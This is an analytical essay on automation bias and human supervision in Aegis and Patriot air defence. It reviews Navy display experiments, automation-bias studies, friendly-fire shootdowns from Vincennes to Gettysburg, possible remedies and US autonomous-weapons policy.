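Accident investigators study the shots that went wrong, but nobody keeps a full record of the times a crew noticed a computer's mistake and held fire. Experimenters can count both the wrong shots and the mistakes that people catch. They can also give people the same problem with different displays, or with good and bad advice. The experiments closest to an Aegis crew's work come from Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a US Navy research programme.

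### The Navy's answer to Vincennes

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, trace the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme to two mistakes. The captain of USS Stark did not fire on an aircraft that was about to attack, and the captain of USS Vincennes fired on an aircraft that was not attacking.

Researchers began by giving experienced officers simulated air defence problems on the Navy's existing displays. The officers mixed up similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. They sometimes kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996, *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*). The Vincennes crew had made very similar mistakes, so these were probably not specific to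 that ship, although the researchers had deliberately made the scenarios crowded and ambiguous. But most errors in these first tests were failures to act, such as not taking defensive measures (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*).

The researchers then built a display for the captain and the tactical action officer. It plotted each aircraft's past height and distance on a graph, so an officer could see a climb without remembering earlier readings. Another panel showed which planned responses were due and when. A third listed the evidence for and against treating the track as a threat, and any assumptions behind that judgement, such as that the aircraft was armed. A later version had an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, much as Admiral Crowe had suggested after Vincennes.

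The designers mostly avoided telling officers what to do. Hutchins and colleagues argued that officers who can see the situation can reason towards a decision, but if they are only told to engage, they have to work backwards to the reasons.

Morrison and colleagues tested the display with eight expert teams. Each team worked through two peacekeeping scenarios with the new display beside its usual equipment, and two with the usual equipment alone. Five independent specialists chose which tracks counted as important. With the display, the teams identified significantly more of these tracks early and midway through a scenario. The difference disappeared by the end, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious by then. With the display, the teams were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking each other for basic data.

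Quicker defence might have saved lives aboard Stark. It is less clear that the display would have saved Flight 655, because the performance measures did not include mistaken shots at friendly or neutral aircraft. The officers rated the evidence panel highly as a protection against such shots, but the experiment did not test whether it prevented them. The experiment was also too small to measure a rare error. Even if no team had fired by mistake in the 16 runs with the display, the true rate could have been as high as 17 per cent of runs, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

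### Training and display together

The final TADMUS experiment added training. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) reports that 96 naval officers, with an average of 9.6 years' service, took part in 16 teams of six. Eight teams took courses in decision-making and teamwork, and their captains and tactical action officers used the display. The other eight had neither the courses nor the display. Each team faced four 30-minute scenarios. A rater who did not know which teams had taken the courses scored those teams higher on exchanging information, communicating and showing initiative.

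The researchers also calculated an efficiency score for each officer:

E = (P − W) / √2

P is the team's performance and W is the officer's own rating of the workload, both in standard deviations from the average. A positive score means the team did well relative to the workload the officer reported.

| Average efficiency | Captain and tactical action officer | Other four members |
|---|---|---|
| Training and display | 0.199 | −0.049 |
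| Neither | −0.315 | 0.081 |

Everyone in a team shared the same P, so the differences across each row come entirely from workload. These differences imply that the two senior officers rated their workload about 0.35 standard deviations below their teammates' ratings with the display, and 0.56 above without it. The display seems to have made the senior officers' jobs feel easier.

The evidence that the trained teams performed better is less clear. Their advantage was largest in correct actions taken late, while the efficiency scores for timely actions were nearly equal (0.012 and −0.054). Johnston and colleagues suggest that the trained teams deliberated more without finding it more tiring. More deliberation would help while an unidentified aircraft is still 40 miles away, but not when a crew has 37 seconds to launch an interceptor. The researchers also could not assign officers to the two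 groups at random or separate the effect of the courses from that of the display.

### How officers judge an aircraft

The display ranked threats by a formula that Navy users found too simple. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher describe later studies of how people experienced in Aegis air defence judge threats. The participants drew on 18 kinds of evidence but typically used only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The most important were, in order, the aircraft's origin, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, its height, its distance from an airway and its radar emissions.

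Participants first formed an idea of what kind of aircraft they were looking at, then checked the evidence against it. Contrary evidence could change how threatening they thought the aircraft was, but Liebhaber and Feher found no sign that anyone changed their mind about what it was. In about 36 per cent of cases where evidence did not fit, participants offered an explanation that reconciled it with their original idea.

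Aboard Vincennes, the first two items on this list were an airfield that fighters used and a false report of a military IFF code. A crew working in this order could have decided the aircraft was an F-14 before considering its height. Knowing the correct height might not have changed their minds. Hutchins and colleagues explain that aircraft above 20,000 feet generally seem harmless and those below 10,000 more threatening, with an ambiguous band in between. Flight 655 was at about 12,400 feet when Captain Rogers turned the firing key. Any airliner that has just taken off has to climb through both lower bands.

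Liebhaber and Feher's team turned its findings into a new formula for rating threats. The formula's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants, accounting for about half of the variation in the human ratings. Officers may find a ranking similar to their own easier to understand, but the correlation does not show that either set of ratings was right. A formula that copies officers' habits will probably also copy their mistakes, and officers could then mistake its agreement for an independent check of their judgement.

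### Directing attention and showing reliability

Automation can help users manage a crowded screen without recommending a shot. *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) tested 27 experienced Navy users on a simulated air defence task in which an algorithm dimmed the symbols of less threatening aircraft. Their responses to threatening aircraft were 25 per cent more timely than with an ordinary display. The users also spot-checked the algorithm's assessments, and the dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they considered threatening.

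These users supervised the automation well, but the design made that easy. Anyone who doubted the algorithm could still examine a dimmed aircraft because, unlike a track that an Aegis doctrine has removed, it stayed on the screen.

A person also needs to know how far to trust an aid. Bryant's *Combat Identification (15au)* (2009) summarises three Canadian experiments on aids that help soldiers on the ground tell friend from foe. People relied more on an aid they trusted, but their trust did not necessarily match its reliability. In the third experiment, a graphic showing the aid's reliability helped participants distinguish targets, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when this information was part of the main display.

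A similar warning beside each track could have helped the operators who came on watch aboard USS Gettysburg without knowing that IFF was malfunctioning. But a display can show only faults that a person or the software has detected, so if a computer loses a friendly reply without registering the loss, its reliability indicator will be wrong too.

### Over-reliance and distrust

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which an automated checklist recommended that pilots in a simulator shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters did so, even though other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made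 the same mistake.

The opposite error, often called algorithm aversion, is to reject automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. An air defence operator may let a missile through by distrusting a correct identification, or kill a friendly crew by trusting a false hostile one.

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, wrote about time-critical military decision aids in 2004. She defines automation bias as accepting a computer's answer and then ignoring contrary evidence or not looking for it. Jovchevski and colleagues, who quote this definition, add that such evidence must be available. They cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as examples, but the Tornado case fits poorly because the battery's crew, with poor communications and little time, may have had no contrary evidence available. The Gettysburg shootdown fits better because several pieces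 of evidence aboard the ship indicated that the jets were friendly.

### Nine countries and West Point

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested these tendencies with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received a second opinion, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing tests. Over-reliance varied with participants' background in AI. The pattern resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge tend to be overconfident.

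Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The error rates below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
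|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain this but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The public took the survey three years earlier, and their practice scores were little better than chance, so they had little to lose by accepting advice. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets could have differed from the public in other ways.

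The last row is probably weaker evidence of distrust than it looks, because the analysis seems to include rounds it should have left out. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520. The researchers say they selected cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, this should have left only about 260 rounds, but the analysis covers 516. The figure of 44 per cent therefore probably includes many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues also warn that a refusal to switch might reflect confidence in one's own answer instead of distrust.

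The random advice also makes the experiment unlike work with a reliable system. Suppose a person is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about a two-way choice, the chance that the adviser is right is

b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

If a cadet is right 77 per cent of the time, an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time would be right in 73 per cent of their disagreements. The experiment's adviser was right about half the time overall, so it would be right in only 23 per cent of disagreements. The cadet should usually accept the first adviser's correction and reject the second's. Rarely switching to the adviser's answer was therefore sensible in this experiment, but it could be dangerous with an accurate system.

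The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they were told the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told it was not. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, which is fair given what the cadets knew. But the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other. Patriot crews in 2003 had also learned to trust their system, so adjusting trust to official assurances is safe only to the extent that the assurances are accurate.

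### Approval, veto and long watches

None of these experiments compared approving each shot with holding a veto, where the missile is fired unless the operator intervenes. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, because their task always asked participants who had received advice to confirm or change their answer.

Suppose a system recommends 100 shots, 90 at real threats and 10 at friendly aircraft. The operator decides in time in 80 per cent of cases and is right in 90 per cent of those.

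| Result | Operator must approve | Operator can veto |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats engaged | 65 | 83 |
| Friendly aircraft engaged | 0.8 | 2.8 |

An operator who can only veto shots stops fewer mistaken ones than an operator who must approve each shot, but far fewer attackers get through. The example assumes that the operator pays equal attention under both arrangements, which an experiment would have to check. Operators who approve shot after shot may start pressing the button out of habit, and those with only a veto may stop watching closely.

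Watching for rare events is difficult even without a weapon to control. Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War, because radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. In his tests, people missed noticeably more signals after the first half-hour. Experience may not prevent such lapses. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

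People can supervise a machine less well when it is very reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of automation research by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A more reliable machine can still be safer overall, even if its operator catches a smaller share of its errors. If a machine is wrong once in 100 cases and its operator misses 30 per cent of the errors, three errors in 1,000 cases get through. If a better machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases and its operator misses 80 per cent of the errors, fewer than one error in 1,000 cases gets through.

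### From the simulator to a ship under attack

The Navy's display experiments are the most likely to apply at sea, because experienced people were doing something close to their own jobs and, in the first display test, each team was compared with itself. If officers lose track of an aircraft's height in a quiet laboratory, they will probably find it no easier to keep track in a gunfight. A display that removes the need to remember the height should help in both settings.

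The error rates are much less transferable to real air defence. The cadets received wrong advice in about half the rounds with an adviser, whereas mistaken Patriot shootdowns in 2003 were very rare relative to the number of friendly flights. People who often see errors may learn to look for them, and volunteers in an experiment already expect something to happen. The TADMUS scenarios were crowded and lasted half an hour, and the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so neither resembled a long, uneventful watch.

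Cadets also worked alone from a picture that, in the easier rounds, contained everything they needed. A ship's crew has to assemble its evidence from several consoles and radio circuits, and aboard Gettysburg some sailors kept their doubts to themselves. TADMUS tested whole teams, but in the final experiment the simulated aircraft could not react to what a team did. A real crew can learn from whether an aircraft turns away after a warning. Danger could also frighten an operator into checking more carefully or firing sooner.

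The Navy could make an experiment closer to the real task by adding a simulated friendly aircraft, wrongly identified as hostile, to a crew's routine watch with the launchers disabled. If the crew did not know when to expect it, observers could record whether anyone questioned the identification, how long that took, and whether anyone told the person with the key.

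## Do these errors come from the machine, the crew or the organisation, and what reduces them?

Official inquiries have mostly listed what went wrong in each shootdown. Researchers have offered four broader explanations of why such errors recur. Hawley argues that people are poor supervisors of nearly autonomous weapons. Kahn and colleagues, writing about automation bias in 2024, emphasise how each service teaches its crews to treat the machine. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that systems this complex will sometimes fail whatever their owners do.

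The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits five well-documented failures.

| Failure | Poor supervision | Service culture | Software development | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Poorly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Poorly | Poorly | Well | Poorly |
| Tornado, 2003 | Well | Well | Well | Poorly |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Well | Well | Partly | Well |
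| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Partly | Poorly | Partly | Partly |

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, wanted to know how Patriot operators could be alert at the right moment. Vane described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In response, Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory began the Patriot Vigilance project. They spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train. Hawley's 2007 report sets out the chain of causes they found:

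1. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them.
2. Tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this, and instructors did not teach crews about it.
3. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 encouraged crews to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.
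4. The Army trained crews in set drills and often put inexperienced people in the key posts.
5. In 2003 the crews trusted the computer's classifications.

The project began because a general was worried about inattentive operators, but it found that most of the problem came from decisions made years earlier. Developers had assumed that crews would catch the classification errors, but nobody had tested whether they could.

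Hawley had warned of problems with automated air defence in an unpublished 1992 paper. A specialist from the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the 2003 war. A warning is better evidence than an explanation made afterwards. But Hawley concedes that researchers can predict the kinds of error far better than their number or timing, so the theory cannot be used to judge whether two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties was many or few.

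Hawley's claim that a badly trained crew makes any system fully automated in practice is too strong for the F/A-18 case. In semi-automatic mode, the order to ready the launchers would not have fired a missile, however badly trained the crews were.

The claim fits the Tornado better, though how much better depends on how long the crew had to decide. They had about a minute according to the British inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley's 2007 report. A well-trained crew could have used a minute to question the classification or wait to see whether it changed. They probably could not have done either in ten seconds, which would shift most of the blame to the software. The two accounts may count from different moments, but neither explains the difference.

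Poor supervision of the automation is a weak explanation for both the Vincennes and Dhahran errors, because the Vincennes crew identified the aircraft themselves and the Dhahran crew had no track to supervise.

### Did the Army trust the machine and the Navy its people?

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army and the Navy, which used similar machines differently. Army guidance made automatic mode the default for Patriot, and Army training emphasised drills over judgement. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. In their account, Patriot crews trusted incorrect output from their system, whereas the crew of the Vincennes disregarded correct information from Aegis.

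But the two services were doing different jobs. The Patriot crews in Iraq were waiting for ballistic missiles, which even Hawley considers too fast for semi-automatic mode. The Vincennes crew had several minutes to assess one aircraft. An Aegis watch also has ten or twelve people, compared with three in a Patriot control station. The Navy may have sailors check tracks by hand because it has enough people to do so, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a service's culture from the effects of its mission and crew size.

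There are also very few cases. The comparison rests mainly on one Navy shootdown and two Army ones, and the Army shootdowns happened ten days apart in the same campaign and involved the same type of weapon. The three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in 2026 do not add to the sample, although New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treated a Kuwaiti Patriot as the likely cause.

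Kahn and colleagues also repeat the mistaken claim that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian. But the senior officers aboard Vincennes believed a shouted report rather than the altitude shown on their consoles, which partly supports the idea that the crew trusted people more than machines.

Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual as evidence of the Navy's scepticism. It warned sailors that their IFF equipment might be faulty. The same passage said that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who followed this advice could doubt the equipment and still fire on a friendly aircraft.

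The Gettysburg shootdown came a month after the paper appeared. Air Force Times reported that investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. A Navy crew had relied too much on its equipment, the mistake the paper associates with the Army. One case cannot refute a claim about general tendencies, and Navy habits may have prevented other mistakes among the more than 30 warships in the same campaign. The comparison shows that commanders can choose how far to rely on a given machine. Researchers could test the effect of that choice by giving two groups of Patriot crews different instructions and running both through the same simulated raid.

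### Software that users see too late

Ding's explanation starts with how the Pentagon buys software, years before a crew uses it. The Pentagon has traditionally used a "waterfall" process. Officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will use it try it near the end, when major changes are slow and expensive.

Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of this kind. In the mid-1970s he pushed for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and remembers screaming at a superior about it, but RCA did not include one. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. After Vincennes, Crowe recommended a similar indicator.

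The Patriot evidence also supports Ding's argument. Operational tests had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. Hawley told Ding that an early control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

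Ding relies heavily on Hawley for the Patriot case, and Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's culture in phrases that also appear in Hawley's 2007 report. The agreement among all three about Patriot is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent investigations would be.

Ding's article does not cover Gettysburg, so the ship provides a further test of its argument. Flawed software development would explain the fleet-wide IFF fault, but not why the strike group left its air defence commander out of the planning.

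Ding's positive example is the software that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. An Air Force unit called Kessel Run had developed it in short cycles with its users. When the number of flights overloaded it, programmers made repairs within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission. The problem was also easier to notice than a Patriot error, because planners could see at once that the program was not loading. A Patriot crew may not know that an aircraft has been misclassified, and so may not report the fault.

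### Normal accidents

Perrow's theory concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Their parts can interact in ways that nobody expected, and one event leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. According to Ding's summary, these properties require incompatible kinds of management, because a fast-moving failure requires central control, while an unfamiliar one requires decisions by the people closest to it.

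The F/A-18 shootdown fits this theory best, because a false track, apparent agreement between two batteries and a new precaution with the launchers combined in a way that nobody had foreseen. The Tornado shootdown and the failure at Dhahran fit poorly because engineers already knew about the faults. Aboard Vincennes, the reused track number was the sort of interaction Perrow had in mind, but its role is uncertain, and the software could have alerted the crew to the change. Several faults combined aboard Gettysburg, but operators had seen the IFF and Link 16 problems for weeks.

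The theory is hard to test because it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often. Any accident can seem to confirm it, and a long period without one does not refute it. It is more useful as a warning about remedies, since each extra check or data link is another part that can interact with the rest.

A rival school studies "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous systems with few accidents by staying alert to small faults and listening to experienced staff. Its standard examples include nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents but also recommends the high-reliability model. He says that Army air defence units did not meet its standards in 2003 or in 2017.

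Such a record can be fragile. Later in the same deployment, the carrier Truman, whose strike group Gettysburg was protecting, collided with a merchant ship and lost two more jets. One went overboard when an arresting wire failed during landing, and investigators found poor maintenance, too few people and too little training, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command.

### What the Army changed, and how it performed in a test

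After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added oversight to the firing process, trained crews on incidents like the shootdowns, and taught them to query the computer about a classification. It also revised the software. One version, Post-Deployment Build 6, was meant to correct many of the faults that appeared in the war.

In the same test, the Army tried a new Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Its staff would take over firing decisions from the small crew in the battery's control station if they could show that they had a better picture of the sky and could act on it in time.

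Hawley's team took part in the operational test in 2006. Hawley reported that wrongful "shootdowns" of friendly aircraft, and the dropped or mismatched tracks that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had completed their scheduled training without reaching the required standard. Organisers often rewrote the test events to suit the crews' abilities.

These results do not show that the new software or the new centre was useless. Crews who had not learned the system might have failed even with good software, and the rewritten events may have hidden other faults. Hawley calls an exercise like this a "hollow test" because it meets the requirement for a test without showing how well the system can perform. The Army's evaluators did clearly conclude that the new version required more of its operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

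The request to release the software nevertheless largely left out the human problems. Army rules help to explain why. A programme manager had to submit a plan for correcting faulty equipment, and evaluators monitored that plan. But the evaluators believed they had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training, so an operator's difficulty could remain unsolved indefinitely if they classed it as a training problem.

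Combat provides little evidence about whether the reforms worked, because mistaken shootdowns are so rare. The rate in 2003 was one for every 20,500 coalition sorties. Even if that rate had not changed, the chance of no mistakes in the next N sorties would be

e^(−N / 20,500)

This falls to 5 per cent only when N reaches about 61,000. Patriot crews would therefore have to fight a war 50 per cent larger than the 2003 campaign without a mistake before their record alone gave good evidence of improvement. Tests can present hundreds of difficult tracks in a week, so a fairly run test is far more informative than a few years without incident.

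### Surprise training and stable crews

The Defense Science Board, quoted by Hawley, recommended training with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Aegis tests before the Vincennes shootdown had too few surprises. Ding reports that crews could often work out roughly where and when a simulated attack would come.

No one has published a comparison of accident rates before and after such training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred when Patriot crews met unscripted situations in tests. That suggests a need for more varied training, but also shows how hard it is to prepare people for something they have never seen. By 2017, the Army had added new material to the courses without making them much longer.

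The Navy started 15 training initiatives after the Gettysburg shootdown, according to TWZ. The investigation's overseer recommended sending the report to dozens of units. Many of the conclusions are withheld from the public version, and the Navy has not published results from the new training.

Longer training takes crews and equipment away from other duties, and simulators cannot easily reproduce extreme situations. Training could also make operators too cautious. If half the apparent missiles in an exercise turn out to be friendly aircraft, operators may learn to hesitate over real missiles.

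Keeping crews together could help without new equipment. Hawley says Army personnel practices move operators on before they become fully proficient. Suppose an operator needs six months to become proficient and stays for a year. Two operators who arrive at unrelated times would both be proficient only a quarter of the time. If they stayed for two years, they would both be proficient 56 per cent of the time. Longer postings would leave the Army with fewer experienced people for other posts, and the operators might fall behind colleagues with broader careers. No published trial shows by how much longer postings would reduce mistaken shots.

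Crew stability would have been only a partial remedy for Gettysburg. Its sailors also needed more practice with the carrier's aircraft and staff.

### Showing the reasons for a classification

A Patriot display could list the evidence behind a classification, such as a steep descent, a course towards the radar and no IFF reply. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might then have noticed that a returning jet with a broken transponder would produce the same evidence. The list would have helped less in the F/A-18 shootdown, because interference could make a false track look like a genuine missile.

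The best evidence for such displays comes from the Navy's experiments after Vincennes, in which officers responded better to threats, but researchers did not measure mistaken shots. Patriot crews now learn to query the system about a track, although nobody has published data on how often this catches an error. Reading explanations takes time and attention. One that takes eight seconds is useful if the crew has a minute, but would use up most of a ten-second decision. During a raid, a crew might have to read a dozen.

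### Better IFF

Better IFF directly addresses the loss of the Tornado and the errors aboard Gettysburg. In December 2025, officers told reporters that contractors were fixing the Aegis software quickly but that work across the fleet was still under way, according to TWZ. The officers did not publish failure rates from before and after the repairs.

More reliable IFF also makes crews more suspicious of aircraft that don't reply. In the earlier example of 98 friendly and 2 hostile aircraft, 3 per cent of the friendly ones, or about 2.9, failed to reply. If further checks spare 90 per cent of these, the crew will shoot down 0.29 friendly aircraft on average. If engineers reduce the failure rate to 0.5 per cent, only 0.49 friendly aircraft will be silent on average. But a crew that trusts IFF enough to skip the other checks could shoot down every silent aircraft, which would raise average friendly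 losses from 0.29 to 0.49.

### More operator control

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot to move towards "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy". This would have interrupted the events that led to the F/A-18's destruction, but it would have made less difference to the Tornado, because a person had already approved that shot. The 2006 test did not settle the question because poor training affected the results.

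Insisting that operators approve each shot would do the most harm in a mass missile attack, when they could be overwhelmed. Even Hawley accepts a high level of automation in that situation.

Crews could use semi-automatic mode on quiet days and switch to automatic for a raid, but they would have to recognise the raid in time and keep track of which mode they were in. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case did not keep track of the mode.

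### Asking a higher headquarters

Hawley wrote that the Air Force took authority over Patriot shots after the F/A-18 shootdown and still held it in 2017. In the arrangements described earlier, however, batteries commonly hold the authority to fire at ballistic missiles. Practice may differ between theatres.

A headquarters with independent information might have saved the Tornado. But in the F/A-18 case, battalion headquarters shared the batteries' mistake, and the staff supervising Gettysburg were slow to use their power to stop the ship from firing.

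Seeking permission for every shot takes longest in a large raid, when there is the least time to spare. In Navy Times' *US Navy updating tactics for sensors, weapons based on Houthi attacks* (2024), Vice Admiral McLane said that a destroyer in the Red Sea might have only 60 to 90 seconds between a Houthi missile's launch and having to shoot it down. An officer at headquarters who took ten seconds over each missile could approve at most six to nine shots in that time. If 20 missiles were launched together, shots at 11 or more would not be approved in time, even before allowing for the time needed to detect the missiles.

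Headquarters could employ more officers, or approve firing on the whole raid with one order. One order would be fast enough, but it would also cover any friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified as one of the missiles.

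## Do law and policy treat these systems as being under human control?

US policy classes Aegis and Patriot as autonomous weapons when they fire automatically, but allows this as long as an operator supervises them and can stop them. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. International law has no special rules for autonomous weapons, and a United Nations conference in November 2026 failed to start negotiations on creating some.

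### Which modes count as autonomous?

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon that lets its operators end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, although its computer may find, track, identify and rank them. Applied to the modes described earlier, these definitions give the following result:

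| Mode | Who selects the individual target | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic firing | The operator | Semi-autonomous |
| Patriot, automatic firing | The computer | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Aegis, Semi-Auto and Auto SM | The crew | Semi-autonomous |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | The computer, using the crew's rules | Operator-supervised autonomous |

Automatic identification alone does not make a weapon autonomous, because a semi-autonomous weapon may also identify targets. An Aegis captain who writes an Auto-Special rule has not selected the targets in the directive's sense, because the rule describes a whole class of objects. A "specific target group" means something like a particular flight of enemy aircraft.

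Patriot is harder to classify when an operator identifies tracks manually but the system fires automatically, because labelling a track hostile may launch a missile. The operator has arguably selected the target if they know this, but not if they think they are only labelling the track.

The categories also don't depend on how good the operator's choice is. An operator who approves the computer's recommendation after a glance counts as having selected the target, as does one who spends a minute checking it.

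### The exemption for defence

A Pentagon directive requires most new autonomous weapons to be approved by three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that engage "materiel targets" in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". To qualify, a system must be defending an installation with people in it or a platform, such as a ship, with people aboard. Aegis protecting its own ship and Patriot protecting an air base both closely fit this exemption.

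The exemption in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covered only "onboard defense" of crewed platforms. The 2023 version added networked defence, which suits a cruiser protecting a carrier or a launcher using a distant radar. The 2012 version also barred these systems from selecting humans as targets, while the 2023 version limits them to targeting materiel (equipment). A fighter presumably counts as equipment even with a pilot inside, so neither wording does much to protect friendly aircrew.

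Other uses fit the exemption less well. A Patriot battery covering an army division on the move, as in 2003, is not obviously defending an installation or a platform. An unidentified aircraft 40 miles away may leave a crew several minutes, so an attack by it is hardly time-critical. Commanders need specific approval to use a system outside the exemption, but they would have to recognise that a use falls outside it before they could seek that approval.

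The exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, not on its type of software. Replacing Patriot's classification rules with a machine-learning model would be one of the biggest changes to the system since the 1980s, but it would not require senior review as long as the intended use stayed within the exemption. The officials who examine novel autonomous weapons might therefore never see the change, although the Army would still have to test the model and get a legal review.

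### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both versions of the directive require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says this does not mean that a human must approve each shot, although people often read it that way. Work adds that the directive does not require a human on the loop either. A captain's decision to activate an Auto-Special rule can therefore count as the necessary judgement.

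The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That reason is fair, since a crew facing a ballistic missile has less time to deliberate than one watching an airliner. But the vagueness also makes the standard hard to fail. The older requirement of "positive human control" had the same weakness, as Hawley complained.

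The directive's detailed rules are more useful because they are testable. Since 2023 they have required controls that make clear to trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. A Patriot display that met this requirement in 2003 would have warned its crew that readying the launchers would fire them. The services must also certify that operators have had the necessary training, a standard the crews in the 2006 Patriot test would have struggled to meet.

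The directive is meant to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and assigns a senior official to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. No such threshold for Aegis or Patriot appears to be public, so outsiders cannot say whether losing two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties was acceptable.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a revised text by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available.

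Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into hitting allies or local civilians so that the host country would restrict American use of its bases.

Congress may set its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons. A Senate committee approved fairly detailed rules in its version of the annual defence bill, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It was unclear whether the Senate's rules would pass.

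### Who answers for an automatic shot?

The law of armed conflict covers defensive as well as offensive fire. Its principle of distinction allows forces to attack only military targets. Its rules on precautions require them to do what is feasible to verify a target, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules in most detail, but it accepts the basic obligations.

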